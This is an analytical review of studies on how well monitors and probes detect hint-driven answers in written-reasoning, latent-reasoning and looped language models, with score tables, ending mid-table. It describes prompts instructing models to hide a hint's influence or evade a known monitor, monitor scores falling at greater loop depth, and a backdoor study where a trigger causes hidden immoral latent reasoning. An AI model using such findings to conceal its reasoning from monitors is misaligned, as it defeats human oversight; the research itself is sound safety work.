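OpenAI's comparison of finished models shows no simple relation between monitorability and size. On the tests that need no tools, Guan and colleagues plotted g-mean² against output length. The small o3-mini had the best combination of high monitorability and short reasoning, followed by GPT-5. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model offered roughly the same trade-off as Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest CoT monitorability, although monitors that saw only its actions and answers did relatively well. These models differ in training as well as size, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of size alone.

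The family of models that OpenAI trained for this purpose is a better test, and it also shows why equally capable models can use different amounts of compute. OpenAI measured capability as the average pass rate on science questions, competition maths and programming problems. A small model that matches a larger one by reasoning for longer writes many more tokens and, as noted earlier, uses more inference compute in total. The monitor therefore has more text to read from the small model, and the comparison does not show how much of the small model's monitorability advantage would remain at equal compute.

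Two models with the same average pass rate can also differ in p₀. They may do equally well on competition maths and science questions but differ in how often they reach the right diagnosis without the patient suggesting it. The hint formula would then apply differently to them despite their equal capability.

Wang and colleagues report that the MonitorBench paper found a negative correlation between capability and monitorability. Dividing by R is unlikely to explain this correlation on tasks where the hint gives the right answer. More capable models should have a higher p₀ on those tasks and thus a lower R, which raises their scores for the same flag rate and would, if anything, hide part of a real decline in monitorability.

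The filter could have the opposite effect. A capable model will have more questions on which a correct hint changes nothing, and those that pass the filter by chance tend to score 0. With fewer real effects and more noise, the model would look less monitorable even if its CoT mentioned the hints it used just as often. We would need results for each question, including unaided success rates, to decide between these explanations. The correlation is a reason to control for capability in any comparison of architectures, but without those results it is weak evidence that capability itself makes a CoT harder to monitor.

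### The monitor's part in the score

Critics of the released evaluations also object that a score mixes the model's legibility with the monitor's skill. OpenAI acknowledges this in its definition of monitorability. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reports everything accurately, but in French, and would score low with a monitor that doesn't understand French. A low score can therefore mean either that the model left something out or that the monitor failed to understand what the model wrote.

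In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan and colleagues point out that a model can skip a step such as 2 × 2 = 4 without becoming harder to monitor if the monitor knows it too. But a stronger model may skip steps that a weak monitor can't fill in. Its score would then be lower than with a better monitor, even if the text omitted nothing a capable reader needed.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the choice of monitor can matter. It applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 responses from 12 open models. In each response, a hint had moved the model to a wrong answer, and the classifiers judged whether the CoT acknowledged the hint. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4% of responses. Adding a panel of language models to judge the responses where the search found none raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 alone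 found acknowledgement in 69.7%.

The models' ranking also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first according to the search and panel but seventh according to Claude, and OLMo-3.1-32B moving from ninth to third. Young attributes the disagreement mainly to different standards, since the phrase search accepts any mention of the hint, while Claude was meant to look for signs that the model relied on it. For sycophancy hints, the search and panel accepted 883 responses that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted 2 that they rejected. Young was measuring faithfulness, but the same difference in standards would change F in the monitorability score, and a monitor that accepts any mention is most likely to flag answers that the hint did not cause.

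Using the same monitor for every model is necessary but doesn't cancel out the monitor's influence. *Learning to Be Monitored* scored the same responses with three monitors, using a version of g-mean². These are the results before any extra training.

| Model | Qwen3-32B as monitor | Llama3.3-70B as monitor | GPT-OSS-120B as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.1 | 60.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 59.5 | 73.5 |
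| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 43.3 | 48.1 | 45.8 |

The Llama monitor gave both Qwen models their lowest scores and the Mistral model its highest. As a result, although Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than Mistral with every monitor, its lead was only 12 points with Llama, compared with 30 with GPT-OSS-120B.

OpenAI's comparison of models from different companies may also depend on the choice of monitor, because all its monitors were OpenAI models. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores of OpenAI's models, if a monitor more easily follows text written in a style like its own. Young recommends reporting the range of results from several classifiers. If two architectures produce text in different styles, that range would help show whether a gap between their scores depends on the choice of classifier.

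## Written and latent reasoning trained on the same base model

Ferreira and colleagues avoided many of the differences between finished models by starting every model from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained one version to answer directly, one to write a CoT first and two to reason in continuous states. Then they tested how well monitors could detect that a hint had changed a model's answer.

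The two tasks were GSM8k and ECQA. GSM8k consists of school maths problems, and its written reasoning contains only equations, such as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9. ECQA consists of common-sense questions with five options, and its written reasoning is a sentence or two of facts that support the chosen option.

### How the latent models learn

The first latent method comes from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*. During training, the same model acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it learns to write the CoT and then the answer. As the student, it sees the question, produces six continuous states and then gives the answer. The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

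L = α × L(teacher) + β × L(student) + γ × L(distillation)

The first two measure errors in the text. The third measures how far the student's activations are from the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher has processed the whole CoT by then, so matching its activations should train the student to store similar information in its six states. Shen and colleagues left the last step of each CoT out of the training data because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it without using the earlier steps.

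CODI does not specify what any single state should contain. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second language model, the decoder, which has to reproduce the first written step from the first state, the second from the second, and so on. The model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions, so researchers can remove it after training to avoid extra computation, or keep it to translate the states into text.

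### Making the models rely on hints

The hint was a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, always the correct one in these tests. A case counted as positive if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The models always chose the most likely next token, so each question had one fixed answer with the hint and one without. Ferreira and colleagues could therefore label every answer individually instead of estimating, as MonitorBench does, what share of the matching answers the hint had caused.

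The monitor saw only the run with the hint. Because the hint was correct, the monitor had to judge whether the model would have got the question right without it. A wrong hint would have made the task too easy, because the latent models seldom gave a particular wrong answer unaided (less than 1% of the time on GSM8k and less than 10% on ECQA). The monitor could then have found nearly all the cases by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

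This table gives each model's accuracy in percent. The last column for each task shows accuracy with the hint after the further training described below.

| Model | GSM8k, no hint | GSM8k, hint | GSM8k, hint, after training | ECQA, no hint | ECQA, hint | ECQA, hint, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25.5 | 47.5 | 99.6 | 68.3 | 75.0 | 97.0 |
| Written CoT | 61.9 | 58.7 | 98.6 | 62.9 | 86.4 | 95.5 |
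| CODI | 55.5 | 30.7 | 94.5 | 66.4 | 67.4 | 96.3 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 29.5 | 93.4 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 98.8 |

The original models were unsuitable for the comparison. On ECQA, the hint effect was 23.5 points for the written-CoT model but only 1.0 for CODI. On GSM8k, it was negative for every model except the direct model.

A simple monitor shows why such differences matter. It flags every answer that matches the hint, so it catches every true case, and its false alarms are the questions that the model would have got right anyway. If the hint never turns a right answer into a wrong one, this monitor's AUROC is

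1 − p₀ / (2 × (1 − TE)),

where p₀ is unaided accuracy and TE is the hint effect. For a model with 25% unaided accuracy, this gives 0.82 when the hint effect is 30 points and 0.69 when it is 60. The monitor and the model's unaided ability are the same in both cases, but the score drops by 13 points because the model follows the hint more often.

Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all the models further on a mixture of prompts with and without hints. They saved a copy of a model each time its hint effect had grown by more than 3 points, and repeated the process with three random seeds. With copies of each model ranging from weak to strong reliance on the hint, they could plot each monitor's AUROC against the hint effect. The extra training changed unaided accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

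### What remains unequal

Models with the same hint effect can still differ in accuracy. With a hint effect of 30 points, the formula gives 0.82 for a model with 25% unaided accuracy and 0.57 for one with 60%. These are roughly the accuracies of the direct and written-CoT models on GSM8k. For this monitor, Ferreira and colleagues measured averages of 0.74 with the direct model and 0.58 with the written-CoT model. The monitor never reads any reasoning, so the gap can't be due to what the models wrote.

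The ranges of hint effects differ too. A correct hint can't raise accuracy above 100%, so on GSM8k the direct model's hint effect could reach 74 points, while the other three models' effects reached only about 40. An average over all of the direct model's copies therefore includes some with larger hint effects than any copy of the other models.

The written-CoT and latent models are closer to each other, with unaided accuracies about 6 points apart on GSM8k, but they use different amounts of computation. In tests with the same base model, Wei and colleagues counted an average of 25.3 tokens per GSM8k answer with a written CoT, 13.2 with latent reasoning and 1.2 for direct answers. The latent models also use six states for every question, while the reference solutions average 3.3 steps for the GSM8k test and 2.1 for ECQA.

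The latent models also learned from written solutions that the direct model never saw, and on maths they made ten passes over the training data, while the direct and written-CoT models made three. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, controlled for these differences by training single models that could answer in all three ways. Latent reasoning then came within 0.4 points of answering directly on two sets of logic puzzles. On GSM8k, a CODI version of the same Llama model did 2.4 points worse with latent reasoning than with direct answers, and 19.9 points worse than with a written CoT.

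So much of the latent models' 30-point lead over the direct one on GSM8k may come from their training, though probably not all of it. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary CODI model based on Llama still solved about 30% of GSM8k problems when they removed its latent steps. That is well below its usual accuracy, so the continuous states contribute something on maths.

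On one of the logic sets, removing the latent steps barely affected most methods, including SIM-CoT. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a similar effect may weaken the signal in the reasoning on question answering. Their direct model was the most accurate of the four on ECQA, so none of the other three clearly benefits from its reasoning there. If the latent models mostly ignore their continuous states, ECQA is a poor test of what happens when important reasoning becomes hidden.

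### What the monitors could detect

Ferreira and colleagues used two kinds of text monitor. They prompted Qwen3-14B, a larger language model, to judge the written CoT, and they fine-tuned a language model on labelled cases. For the latent models, the fine-tuned monitor could also read translations of the states from SIM-CoT's decoder or the logit lens, which lists the vocabulary tokens each state most resembles.

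They also trained probes on the models' activations. The main probe used those at the answer tokens, because all four models produce an answer.

The table shows AUROC averaged over the saved copies. SVAMP (maths) and SIQA (social questions) are new sets that neither the models nor the monitors had trained on. Each GSM8k and ECQA figure is the published score on the new set minus the published change, so it may be off by 0.01.

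| Model | Monitor | GSM8k | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Fine-tuned, answer only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written CoT | Prompted, CoT and answer | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written CoT | Fine-tuned, CoT and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written CoT | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Fine-tuned, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
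| CODI | Fine-tuned, with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Fine-tuned, with decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On GSM8k, a text monitor scored 0.92 with the written CoT and 0.81 with only the answers of either latent model. The logit lens recovered most of that difference, and the probes scored within a point of each other for all four models. The logit lens probably worked because the latent states often resemble numbers from the calculation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered a complete correct solution from the states in 65% to 93% of the problems that their latent models solved.

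CODI and SIM-CoT are the best-matched pair in the study. They have the same base model, the same number of states and almost the same accuracy, and their training differs mainly in whether each state has to encode a particular step. On GSM8k, each monitor used on both models scored within a point of itself across the two. Monitoring SIM-CoT's answers together with the decoder's translation scored only 2 points higher than monitoring the answers alone. Tying each state to a written step therefore did little to improve monitoring here.

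On ECQA, reading the written CoT didn't help the monitor, which scored 0.68, lower than monitors that saw only the latent models' answers. Translating the latent reasoning into text also failed. When asked where the US keeps its gold reserve, SIM-CoT gave the hinted answer, Fort Knox, while its decoder produced six sentences about people having a vacation in a house. Probes did much better on most models, but their scores ranged from 0.78 for SIM-CoT to 0.94 for the direct model. The probe on the written-CoT model scored 0.81, between the scores for the two latent models.

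Ferreira and colleagues conclude from their results that the task and the monitor's access matter more than the reasoning mode. Moving from maths to common-sense questions lowered the fine-tuned monitor's score on the written CoT by 24 points. Access to CODI's activations raised the monitor's score on ECQA by 13 points over the answer alone. The reasoning mode made almost no difference to the probes on GSM8k and had no consistent effect on ECQA.

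### Why the written reasoning helped only in maths

Ferreira and colleagues traced the difference between the tasks to contradictions between the CoT and the answer. In one maths example, the model calculates 20 − 4 = 16, then 16 / 20 × 100 = 80, but answers 60, as the hint suggested. The answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer and in 4% of the others. On ECQA, where they counted a mismatch if the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option, the rates were 26% and 7%. Several options can seem reasonable in a common-sense question, so the model can write plausible support for the hinted one.

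To test this explanation, the researchers took the ECQA cases where the hint had changed the answer and replaced each CoT with one from a random question. The fine-tuned monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82, which confirms that the monitor can use mismatches when they exist. However, the researchers replaced the CoT only in these positive cases, so the monitor could score well by spotting the replacements. The test doesn't establish that a lack of mismatches is the only reason the ECQA reasoning was uninformative.

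The reasoning format may have put the written-CoT model at a disadvantage. A model that has learned to write only equations, or only facts about the options, has little opportunity to write that it is following the user's suggestion, and CoT monitoring depends heavily on such statements. The comparison therefore leaves out much of the monitorability that could be lost when a model stops writing its reasoning, which makes the small difference between reasoning modes less surprising.

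### New questions

The scores on new questions are less favourable to latent reasoning. On SIQA, probe scores fell by 17 points for CODI and 25 for SIM-CoT, but by only 5 or 6 for the other two models. SIM-CoT's probe scored 0.53, hardly better than chance. This matters in practice because a deployed monitor will be used on questions unlike its training data.

The models also happen to be closer in accuracy on the new sets. On SVAMP without a hint, the written-CoT model was right 62% of the time after the further training, and the two latent models were right 61% of the time. On SIQA, all four models were between 50% and 54%. With accuracy nearly equal, the written-CoT model's probe outscored the latent models' probes by 4 and 6 points on SVAMP and by 2 and 23 points on SIQA.

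This is some evidence, though not strong, that monitors for these latent models transfer less well. The two latent models differ by 21 points on SIQA, which is almost as large as the biggest gap between written and latent reasoning. The direct model's probe, at 0.88, also beat the written-CoT model's by 12 points.

### What a probe might be detecting

A high AUROC does not show that a probe has found anything about a model's reasoning. *When Depth Adds Nothing* (Fatima, presented at ICML 2026) gives an extreme example with a looped model of only 2.3 million parameters. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train the model on a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to get the reward. Probes trained to detect the exploit reached an AUROC of 1.0 at every loop depth. But control probes on the model before this training also reached 1.0, as did probes that used only the input embedding, the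 numbers into which the model first converts its input. A single bit recording whether the leak was present reached 0.99. Fatima concludes that looping did not help the monitor in this case, and that studies of this kind should always include an input-based baseline.

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) reports a result that needs this control. Ramjee trained a 124-million-parameter model so that a trigger in the prompt caused immoral latent reasoning while the output stayed harmless. A probe on the first continuous state distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, with an AUROC of 0.95. Ramjee made sure that the probe couldn't rely on differences in the output. But only one group of prompts contained the trigger, in both training and test, so the probe may have detected the trigger rather than the reasoning.

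Ferreira and colleagues avoid this problem because every run that the monitor sees contains a hint. But a monitor could still use the question's difficulty to infer whether the hint caused the answer, without any information about the reasoning. If a problem is too hard for the model and the model's answer matches the hint, the hint probably caused that answer. This may be how the fine-tuned monitor reached 0.87 on the direct model's maths answers, where there was no reasoning to read.

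Other studies have found that such cues account for much of what their probes detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict, before a looped model answered, whether its answer would be correct. The AUROC was 0.683 from the hidden states and 0.681 from the model's output probabilities and six facts about the question. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.81, but only 0.73 after controls. A classifier that used only text features scored 0.78.

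The answer-only monitors in Ferreira and colleagues' study are a partial control because they receive the question, the hint and the answer. On GSM8k, the probes scored 0.90 or more but beat these monitors by only 4 points for the direct model and 9 for the latent ones. On ECQA, the gain was 23 points for the direct model and 13 for CODI, but SIM-CoT's probe did no better than the answer-only monitor. A closer control would train the same probe on the original Llama model's activations as it processed the same questions, hints and answers.

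Even a real gain would not show that latent reasoning is easy to monitor, because the main probe doesn't use the continuous states. Ferreira and colleagues found that it relied mostly on the answer token, which all four models produce. When they restricted the monitors to the reasoning itself, a text monitor generally did better than a probe on written maths reasoning, and a probe did better on the latent states. Both kinds of monitor generally scored lower on ECQA reasoning.

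Training also made the models rely on hints. In the further training on maths, four out of five examples contained a correct hint, so the models learned to copy it. A model that picks up the habit by itself might adjust its reasoning to fit the hint instead of contradicting that reasoning at the last moment, which would remove the most useful signal in the maths CoTs. Larger models may also write more convincing justifications than a 1-billion-parameter model, and Ferreira and colleagues did not test larger or looped models.

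## Changing loop depth inside one model

Researchers can hold more constant than Ferreira and colleagues did by running the same weights of a looped model at different loop depths. Wang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of two Ouro models. They knew of no other open family that reasons well and lets users change the loop depth. They ran each model at its default depth of 4 and then at 6 and 8. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers, so its effective depth rose from 96 to 192, while that of the 2.6-billion-parameter model rose from 192 to 384.

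Going from depth 4 to depth 8 roughly doubles the computation per token, while the weights and training stay the same. Ouro normally has a gate that can end the looping early on easy tokens. The software in this experiment did not support the gate, so every token went through all the loops.

### The tasks and the shared questions

The questions come from MonitorBench. In five tasks (Logic, Science, Engineering, Health, and Safety), the hint is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, the hint is information that the model ought to use. Knowledge supplies a fact that corrects a misleading text, Preference describes what the user likes, and Law Judgment adds evidence to a court case. Each task has 50 to about 200 questions.

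The experiment added two concealment conditions to the plain hint. In direct concealment, the prompt instructed the model to hide the hint's influence. In monitor-aware evasion, the prompt warned the model that a monitor would look for that influence. The models answered each question four times in every condition, and Qwen3.8-27B judged whether the CoT acknowledged the hint and relied on it. On Logic, this monitor and two OpenAI models gave the same verdict in over 90% of cases.

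Wang and colleagues kept only the questions with a positive hint effect at all three depths, so a model's scores at different depths are based on the same questions. This also removes much of the noise that comes from using only four rollouts. The question in the earlier example, on which the hint makes no difference, has about a 5% chance of passing at all three depths, compared with 36% at one.

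### Where the scores fell

The table gives the scores, in percent, of a monitor that reads only the CoT, at depths 4 and 8. Under direct concealment, the monitor's score on the smaller model fell from 77.9% at depth 4 to 41.8% at depth 8 on Logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on Science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on Engineering.

| Task | 1.4B, plain hint | 1.4B, direct concealment | 2.6B, plain hint | 2.6B, direct concealment |
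|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.3 → 64.6 | 77.9 → 41.8 | 73.2 → 71.0 | 73.6 → 57.9 |
| Science | 49.5 → 32.8 | 40.8 → 23.6 | 66.2 → 50.0 | 52.2 → 43.8 |
| Engineering | 70.5 → 63.5 | 54.4 → 43.6 | 55.8 → 56.2 | 47.1 → 43.1 |
| Health | 36.1 → 58.8 | 39.4 → 59.3 | 55.5 → 61.9 | 39.3 → 32.9 |
| Safety | 38.0 → 30.7 | 10.0 → 9.0 | 28.5 → 38.5 | 19.7 → 19.7 |
| Knowledge | 99.5 → 99.5 | 92.2 → 89.1 | 98.8 → 98.2 | 93.9 → 92.0 |
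| Preference | 100.0 → 100.0 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 99.7 → 99.7 | 95.8 → 97.2 |
| Law Judgment | 99.4 → 100.0 | 93.2 → 94.6 | 99.8 → 99.4 | 92.8 → 90.3 |

Under monitor-aware evasion, scores on Logic, Science and Engineering also fell by 4 to 20 points in both models. Under direct concealment, the larger model's scores on all three tasks rose at depth 6 before falling at depth 8.

Wang and colleagues describe the other five tasks as relatively stable. Knowledge, Preference and Law Judgment were stable, but their scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to rise. Health was not stable in the smaller model, which became over 20 points easier to monitor with the plain hint and 20 points easier under direct concealment. Greater depth therefore does not always change the score in the same direction.

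They also link the declines to the concealment conditions, but this is only partly right. With the plain hint, both models' scores fell by 16 or 17 points on Science, and the smaller model's also fell by 11 points on Logic and 7 on Engineering. Better obedience to an instruction to conceal can't explain these declines.

Wang and colleagues read the responses and found that models at depth 4 more often worked openly towards the user's guess. At greater depths, the models tended to use the guess to check their own reasoning or leave it out. In one Logic example, the CoT mentions the guess 22 times at depth 4, 6 times at depth 6 and never at depth 8. The example is hand-picked, but it shows how the score can fall while the CoT still contains evidence of the guess's influence. A CoT that mentions the guess only as a check may count as a miss, although a human reviewer would see that the model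 had been given the answer.

### How much the scores can bear

For the smaller model, the published scores match the share of successful runs that the monitor flagged, without the division by R described earlier. On Health under direct concealment, for example, 249 of the 260 runs at depth 4 succeeded, and the score of 39.36% matches 98 flagged runs out of those 249. On Logic, the scores match 53 flagged runs out of 68 successful ones at depth 4 and 28 out of 67 at depth 8.

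Without the division, a model that solves more questions unaided tends to score lower. This effect can't explain the whole decline on Logic. At depth 8, the smaller model solved Logic questions without the hint in 26 of 200 runs. Even if all 26 were on the questions that counted, the hint would have caused at least 41 of the 67 successes. The score after division would then be at most 28/41, or 68%, still about ten points below the score at depth 4. The same reasoning gives no useful limit for Science, where the model gets more than a third of the questions right unaided.

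The samples are small enough for chance to matter, especially because a question's four runs tend to resemble each other. In the worst case, the four runs would be identical, and the 68 runs on Logic would amount to only 17 independent results. The Logic decline would then be about 2.3 times its standard error, but the Science and Engineering declines would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times theirs. All three tasks declined in both models under both concealment conditions, which is some further evidence that the declines are real, although the researchers singled out these tasks after seeing the results.

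The size of the Logic decline also depends on what the monitor reads. The score fell by 36 points when the monitor read only the CoT, but by 18 when it read both the CoT and the final answer. Of the 67 runs at depth 8, the monitor flagged 28 from the CoT alone, only 3 from the answer alone, and 40 from the two together. At least 9 runs were therefore flagged only when the monitor could read both.

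### Checks on accuracy and length

If the models worked worse at greater depth, that alone might change their monitorability. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at pass rates, the percentage of runs with a correct answer. Here are the pass rates at depth 4 and then depth 8.

| Task | 1.4B, no hint | 1.4B, direct concealment | 2.6B, no hint | 2.6B, direct concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8.5 → 13.0 | 54.0 → 49.0 | 22.0 → 14.0 | 71.3 → 78.5 |
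| Science | 33.6 → 36.9 | 52.4 → 59.3 | 44.1 → 45.3 | 66.7 → 71.6 |
| Engineering | 15.8 → 10.5 | 64.2 → 56.7 | 42.7 → 50.7 | 79.7 → 77.3 |
| Health | 0.0 → 1.2 | 95.8 → 92.7 | 3.1 → 3.9 | 97.3 → 98.1 |
| Safety | 50.8 → 50.6 | 66.9 → 68.1 | 53.7 → 56.1 | 74.8 → 73.6 |
| Knowledge | 47.5 → 42.3 | 87.5 → 88.3 | 57.1 → 58.6 | 95.1 → 93.6 |
| Preference | 32.4 → 33.3 | 52.3 → 49.5 | 31.7 → 33.8 | 54.2 → 54.6 |
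| Law Judgment | 27.0 → 37.0 | 60.5 → 74.3 | 22.9 → 31.3 | 70.1 → 68.4 |

Across 32 cases (eight tasks, two models and two concealment conditions), the change in pass rate from depth 4 to depth 8 had a rank correlation of −0.126 with the change in monitorability (p = 0.493).

This check used pass rates under concealment, when the prompt contained the hint. On Health at depth 4, the smaller model scored 0% without the hint and 96% with it, so its pass rate mostly measures whether it used the hint. Accuracy without the hint is a better measure of ability, but it shows no consistent pattern either. On Logic, Science and Engineering, it rose in four of the six model-task combinations and fell in two, while monitorability under direct concealment fell in all six.

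The other check compared CoT length at depths 4 and 8, since a monitor finds less in a shorter text. This table gives the average number of tokens generated at each depth.

| Task | 1.4B, direct concealment | 1.4B, evasion | 2.6B, direct concealment | 2.6B, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 10,276 → 10,592 | 8,300 → 8,196 | 9,019 → 7,561 | 7,569 → 6,849 |
| Science | 7,082 → 7,432 | 6,605 → 6,826 | 6,656 → 6,866 | 6,623 → 6,535 |
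| Engineering | 7,693 → 8,033 | 7,960 → 8,389 | 6,401 → 6,819 | 6,593 → 7,005 |
| Health | 757 → 1,444 | 1,059 → 1,542 | 945 → 899 | 1,075 → 1,124 |
| Safety | 1,785 → 2,591 | 1,592 → 2,243 | 2,355 → 2,534 | 1,983 → 2,210 |
| Knowledge | 492 → 841 | 516 → 972 | 429 → 496 | 504 → 654 |
| Preference | 591 → 657 | 839 → 891 | 653 → 642 | 816 → 768 |
| Law Judgment | 1,282 → 1,828 | 1,305 → 1,801 | 1,457 → 1,855 | 1,630 → 2,113 |

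The change in length had a correlation of 0.248 with the change in monitorability (p = 0.172). Wang and colleagues conclude that neither pass rate nor length explains the declines.

The correlations only weakly support that conclusion. With 32 cases, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.35 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The results are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.45 to 0.23 for pass rate, and from −0.11 to 0.55 for length. These ranges are too narrow because they are calculated as if the cases were independent, but 16 come from each model and four from each task.

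Knowledge, Preference and Law Judgment also make any relationship harder to detect, because their scores hardly changed. In the 20 cases from the other five tasks, the published figures give a correlation of 0.06 for pass rate and 0.43 for CoT length, just short of the roughly 0.45 needed for significance. Longer CoTs may therefore have made these models somewhat easier to monitor. This is consistent with the smaller model's improvement on Health under direct concealment, where its CoTs nearly doubled in length.

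Individual cases are better evidence that response length is not the main cause of the declines. The largest decline was the smaller model's on Logic under direct concealment, where responses became 3% longer. Across Logic, Science and Engineering, monitorability fell in all 12 concealment cases, although responses became longer in 8 of them. The larger model's responses on Logic became 16% shorter under direct concealment, however, so length may have contributed to that decline.

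### Running a model beyond its trained depth

Neither check addresses whether the models behave differently because they are running at depths not used in training. Zhu and colleagues trained the finished Ouro models with a maximum depth of 4, as *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) also notes, and they describe depths 5 to 8 as extrapolation. Each decline from depth 4 to depth 6 or 8 is therefore between a depth used in training and one that wasn't.

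The smaller Ouro model is a partial exception at 8 loops. Zhu and colleagues used 8 loops for the first 3 trillion of Ouro's 7.7 trillion training tokens, then switched to 4 because training had become unstable. At the same point, they created the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers. With 8 loops, the smaller model therefore returns to an effective depth of 192 layers, which an early version of it used in training. The larger model runs at 384, twice the maximum depth used in its training.

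This may be why the larger model does so much worse on competition problems. Zhu and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, for the Thinking models.

| Model and test | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, OlympiadBench | 70.7 | 71.6 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 1.4B, AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| 2.6B, OlympiadBench | 75.6 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| 2.6B, AIME 2025 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

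The larger model lost about half its accuracy on both tests by depth 8, but on the eight MonitorBench tasks, its average accuracy without a hint was slightly higher at depth 8 (36.7%) than at depth 4 (34.7%). So stable pass rates on these tasks do not show that the model is working normally.

The smaller model's final answers also changed. The Preference prompts asked for a letter and an explanation, but in one example the answer shrank from 156 tokens at depth 4 to 6 at depth 8, just enough for the letter. With the plain hint, the score of a monitor that saw only the answers fell from 46% at depth 4 to 3% at depth 8 on Preference, and from 93% to 32% on Law Judgment. The larger model showed no such decline. If running too deep can make a model stop explaining its answers, it could also change how the model writes about a user's guess, even if the model did no additional hidden reasoning.

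Unstable hidden states are another reason for caution. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, measured how far the states of four looped models were from their values after 128 loops. The states settled quickly in three of the models but kept drifting in Ouro 1.4B. Blayney and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that models with unstable states do not work consistently beyond the number of loops used in training.

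It is also unclear how much extra reasoning the later loops perform. Zhu and colleagues had the smaller model judge whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs had the same meaning, and compared its answers at different depths. The answers at depths 2 and 4 agreed on only 361 pairs. From depth 4 onwards, an additional loop hardly ever changed an answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model never learned to reason beyond its fourth loop, and that its answers converge.

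*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) likewise found that both Ouro models gained little after the first few loops. In a test with short programs whose lines refer to one another, Ouro carried information to the third line in its first loop but still had not carried it to the fifth after six loops.

Doubling the loops may therefore double the computation without adding much useful reasoning. If so, the experiment is a poor test of the worry that motivates it, that a model able to reason more in its hidden states will write down less of its reasoning.

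### What the design isolates

The experiment isolates the effect of running the same weights at greater depth. It rules out differences in parameter count, training data and learned writing style, which can affect comparisons between separately trained models. But both conditions use looping, so the experiment cannot show the effect of looping itself. It also cannot separate the effect of more computation from the effect of running beyond the trained depth.

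Wang and colleagues tried to add a different looped model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn-0125. They ran it at depths from 4 to 64 on 700 school maths problems, and its monitorability was below 1% at every depth. Huginn is a base model that follows instructions poorly, and it sometimes copied the hinted number into a false equation, such as 11 − 6 − 2 = 15. There was no reasoning about the hint for a monitor to find, so they left Huginn out of the main comparison.

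A better control would be to compare a model running beyond its trained depth with one trained at that greater depth. *UpLoop* (2026) did this for accuracy. A model trained with 3 loops and run with 4 averaged 58.55 across a set of benchmarks, while one trained with 4 averaged 58.70. The difference was only 0.15 points, but the test added just one loop and did not measure monitorability. If two such models were equally monitorable at the greater depth, a decline in monitorability would be much less likely to result from running the model beyond its trained depth.

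Researchers could also train a single model with a randomly varying number of loops. Logan (2026) notes in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* that earlier work used this method to produce models that run at a range of depths.

The Ouro models allow a smaller test without new training. Zhu and colleagues trained them to predict the next token after each of the first four loops, so depth 3 is within their training. At depth 3, both models score within a point of their depth-4 result on OlympiadBench. Comparing depths 3 and 4 would cover a much narrower range, but running the models deeper than they were trained to go could not explain any change in monitorability.

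## Looped and ordinary models matched by size or depth

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model with a fixed loop depth, with six ordinary models. Nanbeige has 3 billion parameters and runs through its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 effective layers. They used the same eight tasks, three kinds of prompt and monitor as in the Ouro experiment.

Wang and colleagues chose two of the ordinary models for their similar parameter count, two for their similar number of stored layers and two for their similar effective depth. The last three columns give the average score over the eight tasks, in percent, for a monitor that read only the CoT.

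| Model | Matched on | Parameters | Effective layers | Plain hint | Direct concealment | Monitor-aware evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
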